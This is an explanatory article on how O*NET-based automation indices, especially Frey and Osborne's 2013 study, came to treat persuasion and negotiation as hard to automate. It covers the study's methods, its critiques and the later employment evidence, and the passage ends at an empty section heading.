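# Why task-based automation indices rated persuasion and negotiation safe, and what that means for forecasting AI capabilities

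## What O*NET records and what automation indices try to predict

Automation indices are scores that estimate how far computers could take over, or speed up, the work of an occupation. Researchers usually build them from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database describing the skills, abilities, activities and tasks of about 1,000 occupations. One of the best known comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated the probability that computer-controlled equipment could do the job for each of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne counted persuasion and negotiation among the skills that protect a job from computers. They argued that machines would soon take over legal writing and truck driving, but not persuasion. Within about a decade, large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can converse and write, were changing people's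 minds in controlled trials. Understanding how Frey and Osborne reached their judgement, and in what sense it was wrong, requires knowing what O*NET records.

### How O*NET is organised

O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, replaced an older government handbook, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. Its request to the federal budget office for permission to continue collecting data lists as users people choosing careers, agencies deciding what training to pay for, schools, and employers hiring staff. The request does not list comparing people with machines as a use. Labour-market researchers took up the database because they had little else. A National Academies panel that reviewed it in 2010 knew of no close substitute as a source on what Americans do at work.

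O*NET describes each occupation by its abilities, skills, work activities and tasks. It defines an ability as an enduring talent that can help a person do a job, and lists 52, including Manual Dexterity and Oral Expression. A skill is the capacity to perform a task well, usually developed through training or experience, and the 35 skills include Persuasion, Negotiation and Programming. The 41 work activities, such as "Selling or Influencing Others", are sets of similar actions that occur together in many different jobs. Tasks are much narrower, and each belongs to a single occupation. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) counted 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations in the release they used for *GPTs are GPTs*, an index of how far LLMs could speed up work.

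O*NET includes persuasion as a skill, as the substance of one work activity, and as part of many individual tasks, but not as one of its 52 abilities. The nearest abilities are Oral Expression and Written Expression. A researcher can therefore score occupations on abilities alone without deciding whether a machine can persuade anyone.

Workers in an occupation rate its tasks, work activities and areas of knowledge. Eight trained analysts rate its skills and abilities, using information about the occupation that O*NET's staff supply. Burgoyne and Reeder (2024), in _O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Skills_, give two reasons for using analysts. Analysts probably understand abstract constructs better than workers do, and some workers may inflate their ratings to influence decisions about pay or training. An occupation's persuasion score is therefore the average opinion of eight people who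 have read about the job, not a measurement of how well its workers persuade.

The analysts agree closely. Across the 101 occupations in Burgoyne and Reeder's report, the median reliability of the level ratings was 0.98, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Some of that agreement may arise because analysts who re-rate an occupation can see its earlier average scores. A scholarly review, *The O*NET content model*, criticizes the wording of the items as often vague or overly complex, but also reports that the scores correlate with wages in generally sensible ways.

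Burgoyne and Reeder's tables show that every occupation rated in ten rounds of O*NET has a usable persuasion score, which helps explain why persuasion was so convenient for index builders, who could compare it across the whole economy. O*NET flags a skill as "not relevant" to an occupation when at least six of the eight analysts give it the lowest importance rating. In the latest round, it flagged Installation for 86 of 101 occupations. It never flagged Persuasion or Negotiation in the ten rounds, which together covered 989 sets of occupational ratings. Even farm equipment mechanics have scores for both skills, which O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026) lists as 2.25 out of 7 for persuasion and 1.50 for negotiation.

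In May 2026, O*NET moved persuasion and negotiation under a new heading, "transferable skills". Its *What's New?* page describes work-style ratings that combine AI and expert judgement, but human analysts still rate both skills.

### Importance, level and the human yardstick

Each skill gets two ratings, and people often confuse them. Importance, from 1 to 5, is how much the skill matters to the job. Level, from 0 to 7, is how much of the skill the job requires. The example in O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* is speaking, which is important for lawyers and paralegals alike. Lawyers argue before judges and juries and so need a higher level of it: 70 against 54, on the 0-to-100 range that the O*NET website uses for display. The conversion is

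S = (O − L) / (H − L) × 100,

where O is the original rating and L and H are the lowest and highest ratings possible. A level of 4 becomes 57. The common range invites comparisons that the data cannot support, because each skill has its own set of reference points. A 57 for persuasion and a 57 for manual dexterity do not stand for equal difficulty.

Those reference points, which O*NET calls anchors, are short descriptions of things people do. For Manual Dexterity, level 1 is screwing a light bulb into a socket, level 4 is packing oranges in crates as quickly as possible, and level 7 is performing open-heart surgery. The order makes sense for human hands, since almost anyone can change a bulb, a fast packer needs practice, and a surgeon trains for years. But an engineer cannot tell from the scale which of the three a robot would manage first, or whether a robot that could do one would be any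 closer to doing the others.

The scales for social skills work the same way. These are the anchors in O*NET's current file, with the level in brackets:

| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual Dexterity (ability) | Screw in a light bulb (1) | Pack oranges in crates at speed (4) | Perform open-heart surgery (7) |
| Persuasion (skill) | Solicit donations for a charity (2) | Convince a supervisor to buy office equipment (4) | Change a jury's opinion in a complex case (6) |
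| Negotiation (skill) | Justify a changed work schedule to a manager (2) | Contract with a wholesaler at a given cost (4) | Negotiate a new treaty as an ambassador (6) |
| Selling or Influencing Others (work activity) | Convince a coworker to help (1) | Make a sales pitch (4) | Deliver a major sales campaign in a new market (7) |
| Resolving Conflicts and Negotiating with Others (work activity) | Apologise to a customer kept waiting (1) | Get two subordinates to agree on vacation schedules (4) | Negotiate a major labour-management contract (7) |

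O*NET reworded its skill and ability anchors in August 2021, so the analysts who produced the 2010 data that Frey and Osborne used may have worked from slightly different examples.

O*NET defines *Persuasion* as "Persuading others to change their minds or behavior." This covers both opinion and conduct, which researchers have to measure separately. The anchors on its rating scale rise in stakes and formality as much as in difficulty. Swaying a jury, for example, requires the right to appear in court as well as a persuasive manner, so a system could be extremely persuasive in conversation and never be in a position to meet that anchor.

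O*NET defines *Negotiation* as "Bringing others together and trying to reconcile differences". This fairly describes mediation but leaves out bargaining for one's own side, which is what most people mean by the word. The anchors do include bargaining, in the examples of the wholesaler's contract and the treaty. A single rating therefore covers both skills, and an experiment in which an LLM haggles over a used car tests only part of what the analysts were rating.

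### The 2003 task model

The idea that computers can't persuade predates Frey and Osborne's study. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed a model that classifies work as cognitive or manual and as routine or non-routine. A task is routine if it follows a well-defined procedure that a programmer can write down. Bookkeeping is routine and cognitive, repetitive assembly is routine and manual, and truck driving is non-routine and manual. Persuading and selling are non-routine and cognitive, as are legal writing and medical diagnosis. In the model, computers replace people in both kinds of routine work. People still do the non-routine work, and those who solve problems for a living become more productive as computing gets cheaper.

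The reasoning depended on how people made software at the time. Programmers had to specify the steps, so they could not program a task whose steps nobody could state. A good salesperson cannot write down the rules for winning over a reluctant customer, which was reason enough to class selling as human work. The same reasoning applied to any task whose steps nobody could state, whether or not it involved persuasion or other social skills.

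The 2003 test, which divided tasks into routine and non-routine, soon failed for driving. Frey and Osborne recall that Levy and Murnane, writing in 2004, chose driving as an example of what computers would struggle with. They thought it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that a driver follows when turning left across oncoming traffic. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne concluded that the routine/non-routine line no longer marked the limit of what computers could do, because machine learning lets a system pick up patterns from data that nobody has written out as rules. They moved truck driving and legal writing to the list of tasks computers could do. They still rated persuading safe, but now because they counted social intelligence among the problems engineers had yet to solve. The 2003 test's failure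 for driving did not lead them to doubt its result for persuading.

Frey and Osborne modelled the practical side of their method on research into offshoring. In 2009 the economist Alan Blinder had used O*NET to estimate that 22 to 29 percent of US jobs were or would be offshorable within a decade or two. He looked for occupations that lacked two features that keep a job at home, a fixed work location and face-to-face communication. Frey and Osborne describe their approach as similar but based on different features, and they use cashiers to show why. Cashiers work at a fixed place, face to face with customers, but self-service tills have replaced many of them. The same caution applies to Frey and Osborne's own list, because a machine doesn't necessarily have to reproduce a feature of how people do a job.

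### Capability, time saved, adoption and job loss

Readers can interpret a score on an automation index as a forecast of at least four things: whether a machine can do a task, whether it saves a worker time, whether firms will adopt it, or whether jobs will disappear. These are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

Frey and Osborne were predicting capability. They wrote that they could not fully capture the factors behind decisions to automate, and that they aimed to identify the problems engineers would need to solve. Their most quoted figure, that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk, is an estimate of how much work machines could become able to do, perhaps within a decade or two, not of how many workers would lose their jobs.

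Eloundou and colleagues instead measured whether access to an LLM, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for a task. They call this exposure, and they deliberately do not separate helping workers from replacing them. If a charity's fundraiser can draft appeals in half the time with an LLM, the drafting is exposed, whether or not a person still phones donors. They do not forecast when anyone will adopt the technology, and they warn that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation.

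Adoption depends on costs, laws and the people who stand to lose, as well as on whether a machine can do the work. Frey and Osborne tell the story of William Lee, who invented a stocking-frame knitting machine in 1589 and sought a patent in London. The machine worked, but Elizabeth I refused the patent, saying it would ruin hand-knitters, and the guilds' opposition eventually drove Lee out of the country.

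Even when firms adopt a machine, employment can rise or fall. Frey and Osborne give nineteenth-century figures for making a plough. Two men in an artisan's shop spent 118 hours of labour on one, while a mechanised factory with 52 workers spent 3.75 hours. Labour per plough fell by about 97 percent, but the workplace grew because the factory split the work into small steps that less skilled people could do. Whether total employment rises depends on how many more ploughs people buy at the lower price.

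For persuasion, the four could easily diverge. An LLM might out-argue most salespeople while firms keep their sales staff, because customers want to deal with a person or because somebody has to be accountable for the contract. A mediocre system might also spread quickly through telephone sales because it costs so little. So an index that rates sales work as safe could be right about employment even if it is wrong about what machines can do. Frey and Osborne's claim was about what machines would be able to do, so experiments on persuasive ability are direct evidence about it and employment figures only indirect evidence.

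The difference matters most for safety. A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the system acted on its own. Persuasion is a candidate because a system that can persuade people to buy something may also be able to defraud them. This could happen without any firm adopting the system or any salesperson losing a job, as long as the system is capable of it and someone with bad intentions can get access.

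Capability forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and when. The most useful forecasts include a date and a test, so that others can later score them as right or wrong. Frey and Osborne thought computers were unlikely to take over work that depends on social intelligence, such as persuading, within the next decade or two. Their prediction about persuading had a rough date but no test, because they did not say how persuasive a machine would have to be, and with whom, to prove them wrong.

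## The 2013 Frey and Osborne study: expert labels and a statistical classifier

Persuasion entered Frey and Osborne's estimates indirectly, because their experts judged 70 whole occupations rather than individual skills. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to relate those judgements to nine O*NET ratings, including persuasion and negotiation. From that relationship, they estimated each occupation's probability of computerisation, meaning the probability that it could be fully automated at some unspecified date. The estimates therefore depend on the experts' opinions of those 70 jobs and on which O*NET ratings correlated with those opinions.

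### Labelling 70 occupations

Offshoring researchers had scored jobs in two ways. Blinder read the job descriptions and scored each occupation by judgement, while the economists Jensen and Kletzer computed a ranking from O*NET variables. Judgement is hard to replicate, and researchers can skew it towards what they already believe. But Blinder found that some earlier formula-based rankings put lawyers and judges among the jobs easiest to move abroad, and data entry keyers among the hardest. Frey and Osborne combined the methods, using judgement for a tenth of their 702 occupations and a formula for the rest.

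Frey and Osborne labelled the 70 occupations with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford University's engineering department. For each job, they looked over O*NET's description and task list and asked whether the tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data" for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them. They gave a job a 1 only if they considered every task automatable, after allowing for ways to simplify the work, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the jobs they felt most confident about.

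In the published ranking, 37 of the 70 hand-labelled occupations are marked 1 (automatable), including cashiers, accountants, loan officers, paralegals, taxi drivers and dishwashers. The other 33 are marked 0 (not automatable), including chief executives, lawyers, judges, clergy, nurses, hairdressers, waiters and economists.

The question was whether tasks could be "specified", which partly keeps the 2003 test that a programmer had to be able to write the steps down. But the condition about big data also let the group count tasks that a system could learn from examples. The question was also limited to state-of-the-art equipment, meaning that of 2013, yet Frey and Osborne applied the answers to the next decade or two. An expert could have been right about the machines of 2013 and still have given a label that was wrong for those of 2023.

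The all-or-nothing rule also limits what we can infer from a label about any one skill. Lawyers would get a 0 if machines could write very persuasive briefs but couldn't do some other part of the job.

### From nine ratings to a probability

Frey and Osborne identified three engineering bottlenecks, or types of work that they expected to resist automation, and chose nine O*NET variables to represent them:

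- For perception and manipulation, they used Finger Dexterity, Manual Dexterity, and how often a job involves cramped spaces and awkward positions.
- For creative intelligence, they used Originality and knowledge of Fine Arts.
- For social intelligence, which they thought hard to engineer because it depends on reading emotions and on unstated common sense, they used Social Perceptiveness, Negotiation, Persuasion, and Assisting and Caring for Others.

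Four of the nine variables are social. Frey and Osborne used O*NET's level rating, the one anchored to examples of human performance, for every variable except the cramped-space one, which records frequency.

The next step was to find a rule connecting the nine ratings to the 70 labels. Call an occupation's ratings x and its label y. The model gives each occupation a hidden score f(x), which can be any number, positive or negative, and which Frey and Osborne describe as a continuous measure of automatability. A logistic function turns the score into a probability:

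P(y = 1 | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)).

The probability that an occupation is automatable is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)), where *s* is its score. A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Very high and very low scores bring the probability close to 1 or 0, but it never reaches either.

Ordinary logistic regression would make f a weighted sum of the nine ratings, so that an extra point of persuasion always moved the score in the same direction. Frey and Osborne tried this and preferred a Gaussian process, which assumes only that occupations with similar ratings should have similar scores. A covariance function sets how similar. The one they selected, the exponentiated quadratic, has the standard form

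k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²),

where |x − x′| is the distance between two occupations' ratings, ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance, and s² sets how widely scores can vary. If the experts labelled an occupation 1, its near neighbours get higher scores and distant occupations are hardly affected. An occupation unlike any of the 70 gets a probability near one half, because the model starts from a score of zero.

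A Gaussian process can also capture combinations of traits. For example, persuasion might matter only in jobs that also require originality. Because of this flexibility, the model has no single weight for persuasion that a reader could look up, unlike a regression.

Frey and Osborne treated the experts' labels as imperfect measurements of whether a job was truly automatable, so the model's estimates could differ from them. For six of the 70 labelled occupations, the estimated probability of being automatable fell on the opposite side of 0.5 from the label. Surveyors and judicial law clerks were labelled automatable but scored 0.38 and 0.41. Transport and storage managers, maids, hunters and trappers, and waiters were labelled not automatable but scored between 0.59 and 0.94.

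Waiters, at 0.94, were the most extreme case. Osborne and Frey (2018) later defended the method in *Automation and the future of work* and counted this as a success for the algorithm over the experts, because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. The chain is evidence that a restaurant can manage without waiters if it changes how it serves food. It is weaker evidence that a machine can do what waiters do, which is closer to the question the experts answered.

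### What the accuracy figure measures

To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne randomly split the 70 labelled occupations in half, fitted the model to one half and predicted the labels of the other. They did this 100 times and reported the average AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random held-out occupation that the experts labelled 1 higher than a random one they labelled 0. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The selected model averaged 0.894, against 0.827 for logistic regression.

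The AUC of 0.894 measures how well the classifier reproduced the experts' own labels, not how well it predicted automation, since the test used no later outcomes. Frey and Osborne interpret it this way too, concluding that their judgements were "systematically and consistently related" to the O*NET variables. If the experts had underrated machines in every job that involves persuading people, the classifier would have learned that consistent error, and the AUC could have been just as high.

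The choice of occupations probably inflates the figure too. The group labelled the jobs it was surest about, so the held-out halves consisted of relatively clear cases. The model was needed for the other 632 occupations, which the group was less sure about. Frey and Osborne also took the 100 splits as evidence that a slightly different set of 70 would have given similar results, but the splits only reshuffle one group's labels. Asking a second group of experts to label the occupations would have been a better test of whether the labels were sound.

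The same measure became their main defence when other researchers produced much lower estimates. A group at the University of Mannheim put the share of US jobs at risk at 9 percent, and the OECD put the share across its member countries at 14 percent. Osborne and Frey replied that their non-linear model predicted held-out labels better than the OECD's linear one. They called this the only reasonable way to compare the models, since both studies had taken all their information on automatability from the original 70 labels. Their argument is fair about which model reproduces the labels better, but it doesn't show whether the labels were right.

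### How strongly persuasion went with safety

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7 and low risk if it was below 0.3. They reported the average of each bottleneck variable in the three resulting groups, on a 0-to-100 scale. The last column below gives the gap between the low-risk and high-risk groups in standard deviations. Persuasion averages 48 in the low-risk group and 32 in the high-risk group, with standard deviations of 7.1 and 7.8. The pooled standard deviation is about 7.5, so the gap is (48 − 32) / 7.5, or about 2.1.

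| O*NET variable | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Low minus high, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 | 3.1 |
| Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 | 2.1 |
| Social Perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 | 2.1 |
| Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Assisting and Caring for Others | 48 | 41 | 34 | 0.9 |
| Fine Arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Finger Dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 | −0.4 |
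| Cramped Work Space | 19 | 37 | 31 | −0.7 |
| Manual Dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 | −0.9 |

If both groups followed a bell curve, a gap of 2.1 standard deviations would mean that a typical low-risk occupation requires more persuasion than about 98 percent of high-risk ones. Negotiation separates the groups less sharply, and originality more sharply than either. Manual dexterity ratings are higher in the jobs most at risk, although Frey and Osborne had chosen dexterity as a sign that work is hard to automate.

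Persuasion did much less to separate medium-risk from high-risk jobs, whose average scores were only three points apart. In practice, it separated a safe group, largely managers and professionals, from everyone else.

None of this is separate evidence that persuasion prevents automation, because the model computed the probabilities from these same nine ratings. The low-risk jobs score high on persuasion partly because the model had learned to treat such jobs as safe. Jobs that need a lot of persuasion also tend to need originality and social perceptiveness, so the averages cannot show which of the three lowered the probabilities.

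The absolute levels are also lower than the word "bottleneck" suggests, and even the jobs that the model rated safe did not, on average, require exceptional persuasion. On O*NET's original scale from 0 to 7, the low-risk average of 48 is about 3.4, and the high-risk average of 32 is about 2.2. Judged by O*NET's current examples, the average low-risk job requires somewhat less persuasion than convincing a supervisor to buy office equipment, and the average high-risk job requires slightly more than soliciting donations for a charity.

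### Safe executives and doomed telemarketers

It is therefore only half true that the study rated persuasion safe. A high persuasion rating went with a low probability of computerisation, but many people who persuade for a living ended up near the top of the risk ranking. These are some of the sales, legal and managerial scores:

| Occupation | Expert label | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|---|
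| Sales engineers | none | 0.0041 |
| Sales managers | none | 0.013 |
| Chief executives | 0 | 0.015 |
| Securities and financial services sales agents | none | 0.016 |
| Lawyers | 0 | 0.035 |
| Arbitrators, mediators and conciliators | none | 0.06 |
| Public relations specialists | none | 0.18 |
| Judges and magistrates | 0 | 0.40 |
| Advertising sales agents | none | 0.54 |
| Real estate sales agents | none | 0.86 |
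| Insurance sales agents | none | 0.92 |
| Retail salespersons | none | 0.92 |
| Door-to-door sales workers and street vendors | none | 0.94 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 1 | 0.94 |
| Cashiers | 1 | 0.97 |
| Real estate brokers | none | 0.97 |
| Telemarketers | none | 0.99 |

Telemarketers ranked as the most open to automation of all 702 occupations. Sales engineers, who sell technical products, ranked 14th safest, one place ahead of physicians and surgeons.

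Frey and Osborne wrote that it "seems counterintuitive" for sales jobs to face a wave of computerisation when they are likely to require a high degree of social intelligence. They argued that the high-risk sales jobs, such as cashiers, counter and rental clerks, and telemarketers, involve dealing with people but do not necessarily need much social intelligence. They took the spread of scores as a sign that the model could distinguish between jobs within the same broad category.

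This explanation is convincing for cashiers, who mostly take payments. It is less convincing for telemarketers, who have to change a stranger's mind in a few minutes. It seems weaker still for insurance agents and real estate brokers, whom Frey and Osborne do not discuss. They also don't explain why selling securities scores 0.016 and selling insurance scores 0.92.

The labels offer little help, because the experts labelled only one sales occupation, cashiers. The model inferred the scores for telemarketers, insurance agents and sales engineers from jobs with similar ratings, so a sales engineer's low score might reflect originality as much as persuasion. The experts did label chief executives and lawyers, and the model's scores for those jobs largely match their labels.

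The whole ranking would make sense as a forecast about *levels* of persuasion, in which machines might manage scripted, low-stakes selling long before they could persuade a board of directors. That forecast is more interesting than the claim that persuasion is safe, but it assumes that O*NET's levels put persuasive tasks in the order in which machines will learn them, which the study does not test.

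### Coelli and Borland's critique

The most detailed examination of the method is *Behind the headline number*, by the University of Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019). They reviewed each stage and found the most serious problems in the first, the labelling. Frey and Osborne had not explained how they combined the experts' opinions, and some of the labels suggested that the experts did not know the jobs very well.

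Coelli and Borland's main example is accountants and auditors. The experts gave this occupation a 1, meaning that machines could do all of it. O*NET's task list includes interviewing workers to check that they follow the rules, conferring with company officials, supervising audits and recommending changes to a firm's financial activities. Coelli and Borland doubted that anyone who had read the list could call every task automatable. They added that interpretation was usually thought to be beyond AI. This second argument is now much weaker because LLMs routinely interpret documents, but the first is still a valid criticism of labels about the equipment of 2013.

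Coelli and Borland also objected to the condition that big data be available, because collecting information is a large part of many jobs. Of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations that the experts had labelled automatable, 12 had average or higher O*NET ratings for the work activity "getting information". The question assumed that the data would already exist, which left out some of the work the machine was supposed to take over. Coelli and Borland also suspected that technologists tend to overestimate the effect of technology, much as surgeons have overestimated the effect of their treatments. If so, the bias did not extend to work that depends on dealing with people, since the experts thought clergy, therapists and lawyers were safe.

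Coelli and Borland also criticized the choice of variables. Frey and Osborne used nine of O*NET's 246 job characteristics without explaining in any detail why they chose those over the alternatives. For example, writing, design and complex problem-solving could all have represented creative intelligence. Coelli and Borland quote the economist David Autor, who had warned that researchers using O*NET are more or less forced to "pick and choose" among its scales, and said he was only moderately comfortable with the practice.

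Coelli and Borland then checked whether the nine variables behaved like bottlenecks. They compared the average level of each variable in occupations labelled 1 and occupations labelled 0. They did the same with the model's predicted probabilities for 698 occupations, estimating how much each variable changes as the probability goes from 0 to 1. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression to the 70 labels using all nine variables at once. The results are below, with standard errors in brackets. If a variable is a bottleneck, its numbers should be negative.

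| O*NET variable | Labelled 1 compared with labelled 0 (levels) | Predicted probability 1 compared with 0 (levels) | Effect of one extra level on the chance of a 1, other variables held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | −0.82 (0.16) | −1.21 (0.05) | −0.20 (0.15) |
| Negotiation | −0.68 (0.16) | −1.08 (0.06) | +0.37 (0.17) |
| Social Perceptiveness | −0.91 (0.15) | −1.24 (0.05) | −0.63 (0.18) |
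| Assisting and Caring for Others | −1.10 (0.30) | −1.33 (0.12) | −0.01 (0.03) |
| Originality | −1.00 (0.16) | −1.60 (0.05) | −0.16 (0.11) |
| Fine Arts | −0.49 (0.16) | −0.83 (0.11) | −0.08 (0.14) |
| Finger Dexterity | −0.07 (0.16) | +0.27 (0.07) | +0.19 (0.09) |
| Manual Dexterity | +0.26 (0.30) | +1.07 (0.12) | −0.14 (0.05) |
| Cramped Work Space | −0.02 (0.16) | +0.42 (0.07) | −0.17 (0.06) |

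Considered individually, the social and creative variables are related to automation as Frey and Osborne expected, but the physical variables are not clearly related to the experts' labels. In the model's predictions, the physical variables are associated with a *higher* probability of automation. Coelli and Borland tried simpler models in case the Gaussian process was responsible, but the unexpected result persisted in a weaker form. They concluded that the labels were probably at fault. The experts had marked many jobs that need skilled hands as automatable, which contradicted the theory that manipulation was a bottleneck.

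In the last column, where the regression accounts for the other eight variables, persuasion has no clear effect, since its estimate is not much larger than its standard error. Unexpectedly, among otherwise similar jobs, those requiring more negotiation were *more* likely to have been labelled automatable. Social perceptiveness has by far the strongest negative effect. These estimates come from only 70 occupations and nine overlapping variables, and Coelli and Borland warn that the overlap probably affects them, so they don't establish that the experts thought negotiation was easy for machines. A safer conclusion is that the labels contain very little information about persuasion or negotiation as distinct skills.

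Coelli and Borland also point out that if persuasion is a bottleneck, a job that depends on it should be impossible to automate fully, however easily the rest of the job could be automated. They thought it unclear whether the model was flexible enough to represent this. The telemarketer's score suggests that it may not have been, unless telemarketers hardly need to persuade.

Two of the study's striking results depend on technical choices. Frey and Osborne found many jobs with very high or very low probabilities and few in between, which they read as two waves of automation with a plateau between them. Coelli and Borland thought this pattern more likely came from using a logistic function on labels split almost evenly between 1 and 0. The headline share of jobs at risk also depends heavily on the cut-off of 0.7. Coelli and Borland calculated that a cut-off of 0.5 would have put 64 percent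 of workers at high risk, and a cut-off of 0.9 only 31 percent.

### The scores against US employment

Coelli and Borland also tested whether the scores helped explain which US occupations grew faster than others between 2013 and 2018. They did not require the scores to predict exact job numbers.

On their own, the scores predicted employment growth weakly. Occupations with an automation probability near 0 grew by about 13 percent over the five years, and those with a probability near 1 grew by about 6 percent. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006), but the scores accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth. Employment in the high-risk group as a whole rose by about 7 percent. The number of personal care aides, an occupation the model rated high risk (0.74), grew from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

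The scores added little to the explanation of growth once Coelli and Borland controlled for the older division of jobs into routine and non-routine, cognitive and manual. The estimated difference in growth fell from 6.6 to 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.345). The older categories remained clearly related to growth, with routine cognitive jobs growing about 9 points less than non-routine cognitive ones. Much of this is because the two schemes overlap. In 2013, 81 percent of employment in routine cognitive work was in the high-risk group, compared with 12 percent in non-routine cognitive work.

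The scheme that better explained employment did not treat sales as protected. The 2003 model had listed selling among non-routine tasks, but in sorting whole occupations, Coelli and Borland followed a later convention that puts sales jobs with office work in the *routine* cognitive group. Their result therefore does not vindicate the 2003 model's treatment of selling.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared the 2013 scores with changes in US employment from 2019 to 2024, a period that includes the first years of LLMs. It covered 70 occupations taken from lists of the jobs in which Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was most and least applicable. These are different from the 70 that the experts had labelled. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in high-risk occupations and 6 percent in medium-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in low-risk ones. Telemarketers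 had the largest fall, at 51 percent.

That may be a success for the highest score in the ranking, but the largest increase, 131 percent, was also in a high-risk occupation, fashion and other models. Without that occupation, employment in high-risk occupations would have fallen by about 6 percent on average. Among other sales jobs, employment fell 25 percent for advertising sales agents (0.54) and rose 14 percent for sales representatives for various services (0.85). Broady and colleagues stress that the pandemic and shifts in demand affected these figures, and that the figures do not show what caused any of the changes.

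Studies that used other lists of vulnerable jobs also found no collapse in employment in those jobs. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* used its own measure of risk and found that, across 21 countries, employment grew over about a decade by 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk ones. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined occupations that well-known writings on automation had cited as vulnerable and found little sign that job losses in them were speeding up.

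Frey and Osborne had already answered all such comparisons in the original study. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", which would also depend on wages, regulation and politics. They also noted that their scores, which concern full automation, miss cases where a machine takes over some tasks and frees the worker for others. Coelli and Borland accepted that the scores concerned technological potential, and chose their modest test for that reason.

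In 2018, Osborne and Frey wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction" but an estimate of how exposed existing jobs were to recent advances, and that it did not estimate the pace of change. This is hard to reconcile with parts of the 2013 text, where they suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline" and expected high-probability jobs to be replaced relatively soon. Axios' *Expert doubles down* also reports that Frey stood by the 47 percent figure and expected retail work to vanish in the coming decades.

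If the scores are not predictions, neither the slow change in employment nor the fall in telemarketing is evidence about whether they are right. The remaining evidence for them is the AUC, which depends on labels that one group of researchers chose by judgement in 2013. The published labels cover occupations such as lawyers, clergy and marketing specialists, but not persuasion itself.

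## Later indices: abilities, task rubrics and simulated work

Most researchers after Frey and Osborne divided jobs into abilities, work activities or tasks, scored each part and combined the scores, instead of asking whether a machine could do a whole occupation. This meant a job could be partly exposed to AI. Persuasion affected a job's score only if the researchers had included it as one of the parts, and its effect depended on what they asked about each part.

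### Abilities linked to AI applications

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, adapted an index they had been developing since 2018. It links O*NET's 52 abilities to ten applications of AI, including language modelling, translation, image recognition and strategy games. Members of the public judged how closely each application relates to each ability. The index combines their answers in two steps:

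A_j = Σ_i α_i x_ij

E_k = Σ_j (A_j × L_jk × I_jk) / Σ_j (L_jk × I_jk)

Here x_ij is how closely application *i* relates to ability *j*, and α_i is the weight given to that application. A_j is the exposure of ability *j*. The second line averages these exposures for occupation *k*, giving more weight to abilities that the occupation requires at a high level (L) and that matter most to it (I).

The original index gave every application a weight of 1. For the 2023 version, Felten and colleagues kept that weight for language modelling and set the other nine to 0. This hardly changed the results, as the new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones. The public probably linked both language modelling and AI in general to mental abilities more than physical ones.

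A high score means that a job relies on abilities people associate with language models. The formula does not measure how well AI performs, so a job can score high even if a language model does it badly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Oral Expression has an exposure of 0.9 and Trunk Strength 0.1, and that a telemarketer's weights for them are 8 and 1. The telemarketer's score is (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1) / 9, or 0.81. A shop assistant who talks just as much but also lifts boxes might have weights of 8 and 8, which gives 0.50. If a more demanding job doubled both of the telemarketer's weights, its score would still be 0.81. The index depends on the mix of abilities in a job, so it cannot distinguish routine selling from highly skilled persuasion.

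Persuasion and Negotiation are skills in O*NET, not abilities, so neither enters the formula. Several occupations that depend on them still rank high among the more than 700 that Felten and colleagues scored:

| Occupation | Rank for exposure to language modelling, 2023 | Frey and Osborne's probability, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 1 | 0.99 |
| Arbitrators, mediators and conciliators | 16 | 0.06 |
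| Public relations specialists | 34 | 0.18 |
| Door-to-door sales workers and street vendors | 36 | 0.94 |
| Lawyers | 50 | 0.035 |
| Insurance sales agents | 58 | 0.92 |
| Real estate brokers | 79 | 0.97 |
| Sales managers | 96 | 0.013 |
| Securities and financial services sales agents | 105 | 0.016 |
| Sales engineers | 179 | 0.0041 |
| Real estate sales agents | 241 | 0.86 |
| Retail salespersons | 308 | 0.92 |

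Both studies put telemarketers first, but Frey and Osborne rated mediators and lawyers safe, while Felten and colleagues rated them highly exposed. Part of the difference is that exposure includes help as well as replacement. Felten and colleagues imagined a language model suggesting replies to a telemarketer during a call, and also a bot making the call, and their index does not distinguish the two. Still, someone who used the index in March 2023 to find jobs that language models might change would have looked at mediation and telephone sales straight away. Those jobs ranked high because the index left out social skills, not because Felten and colleagues judged that machines had acquired them.

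### Patents, suitability for machine learning and social bottlenecks

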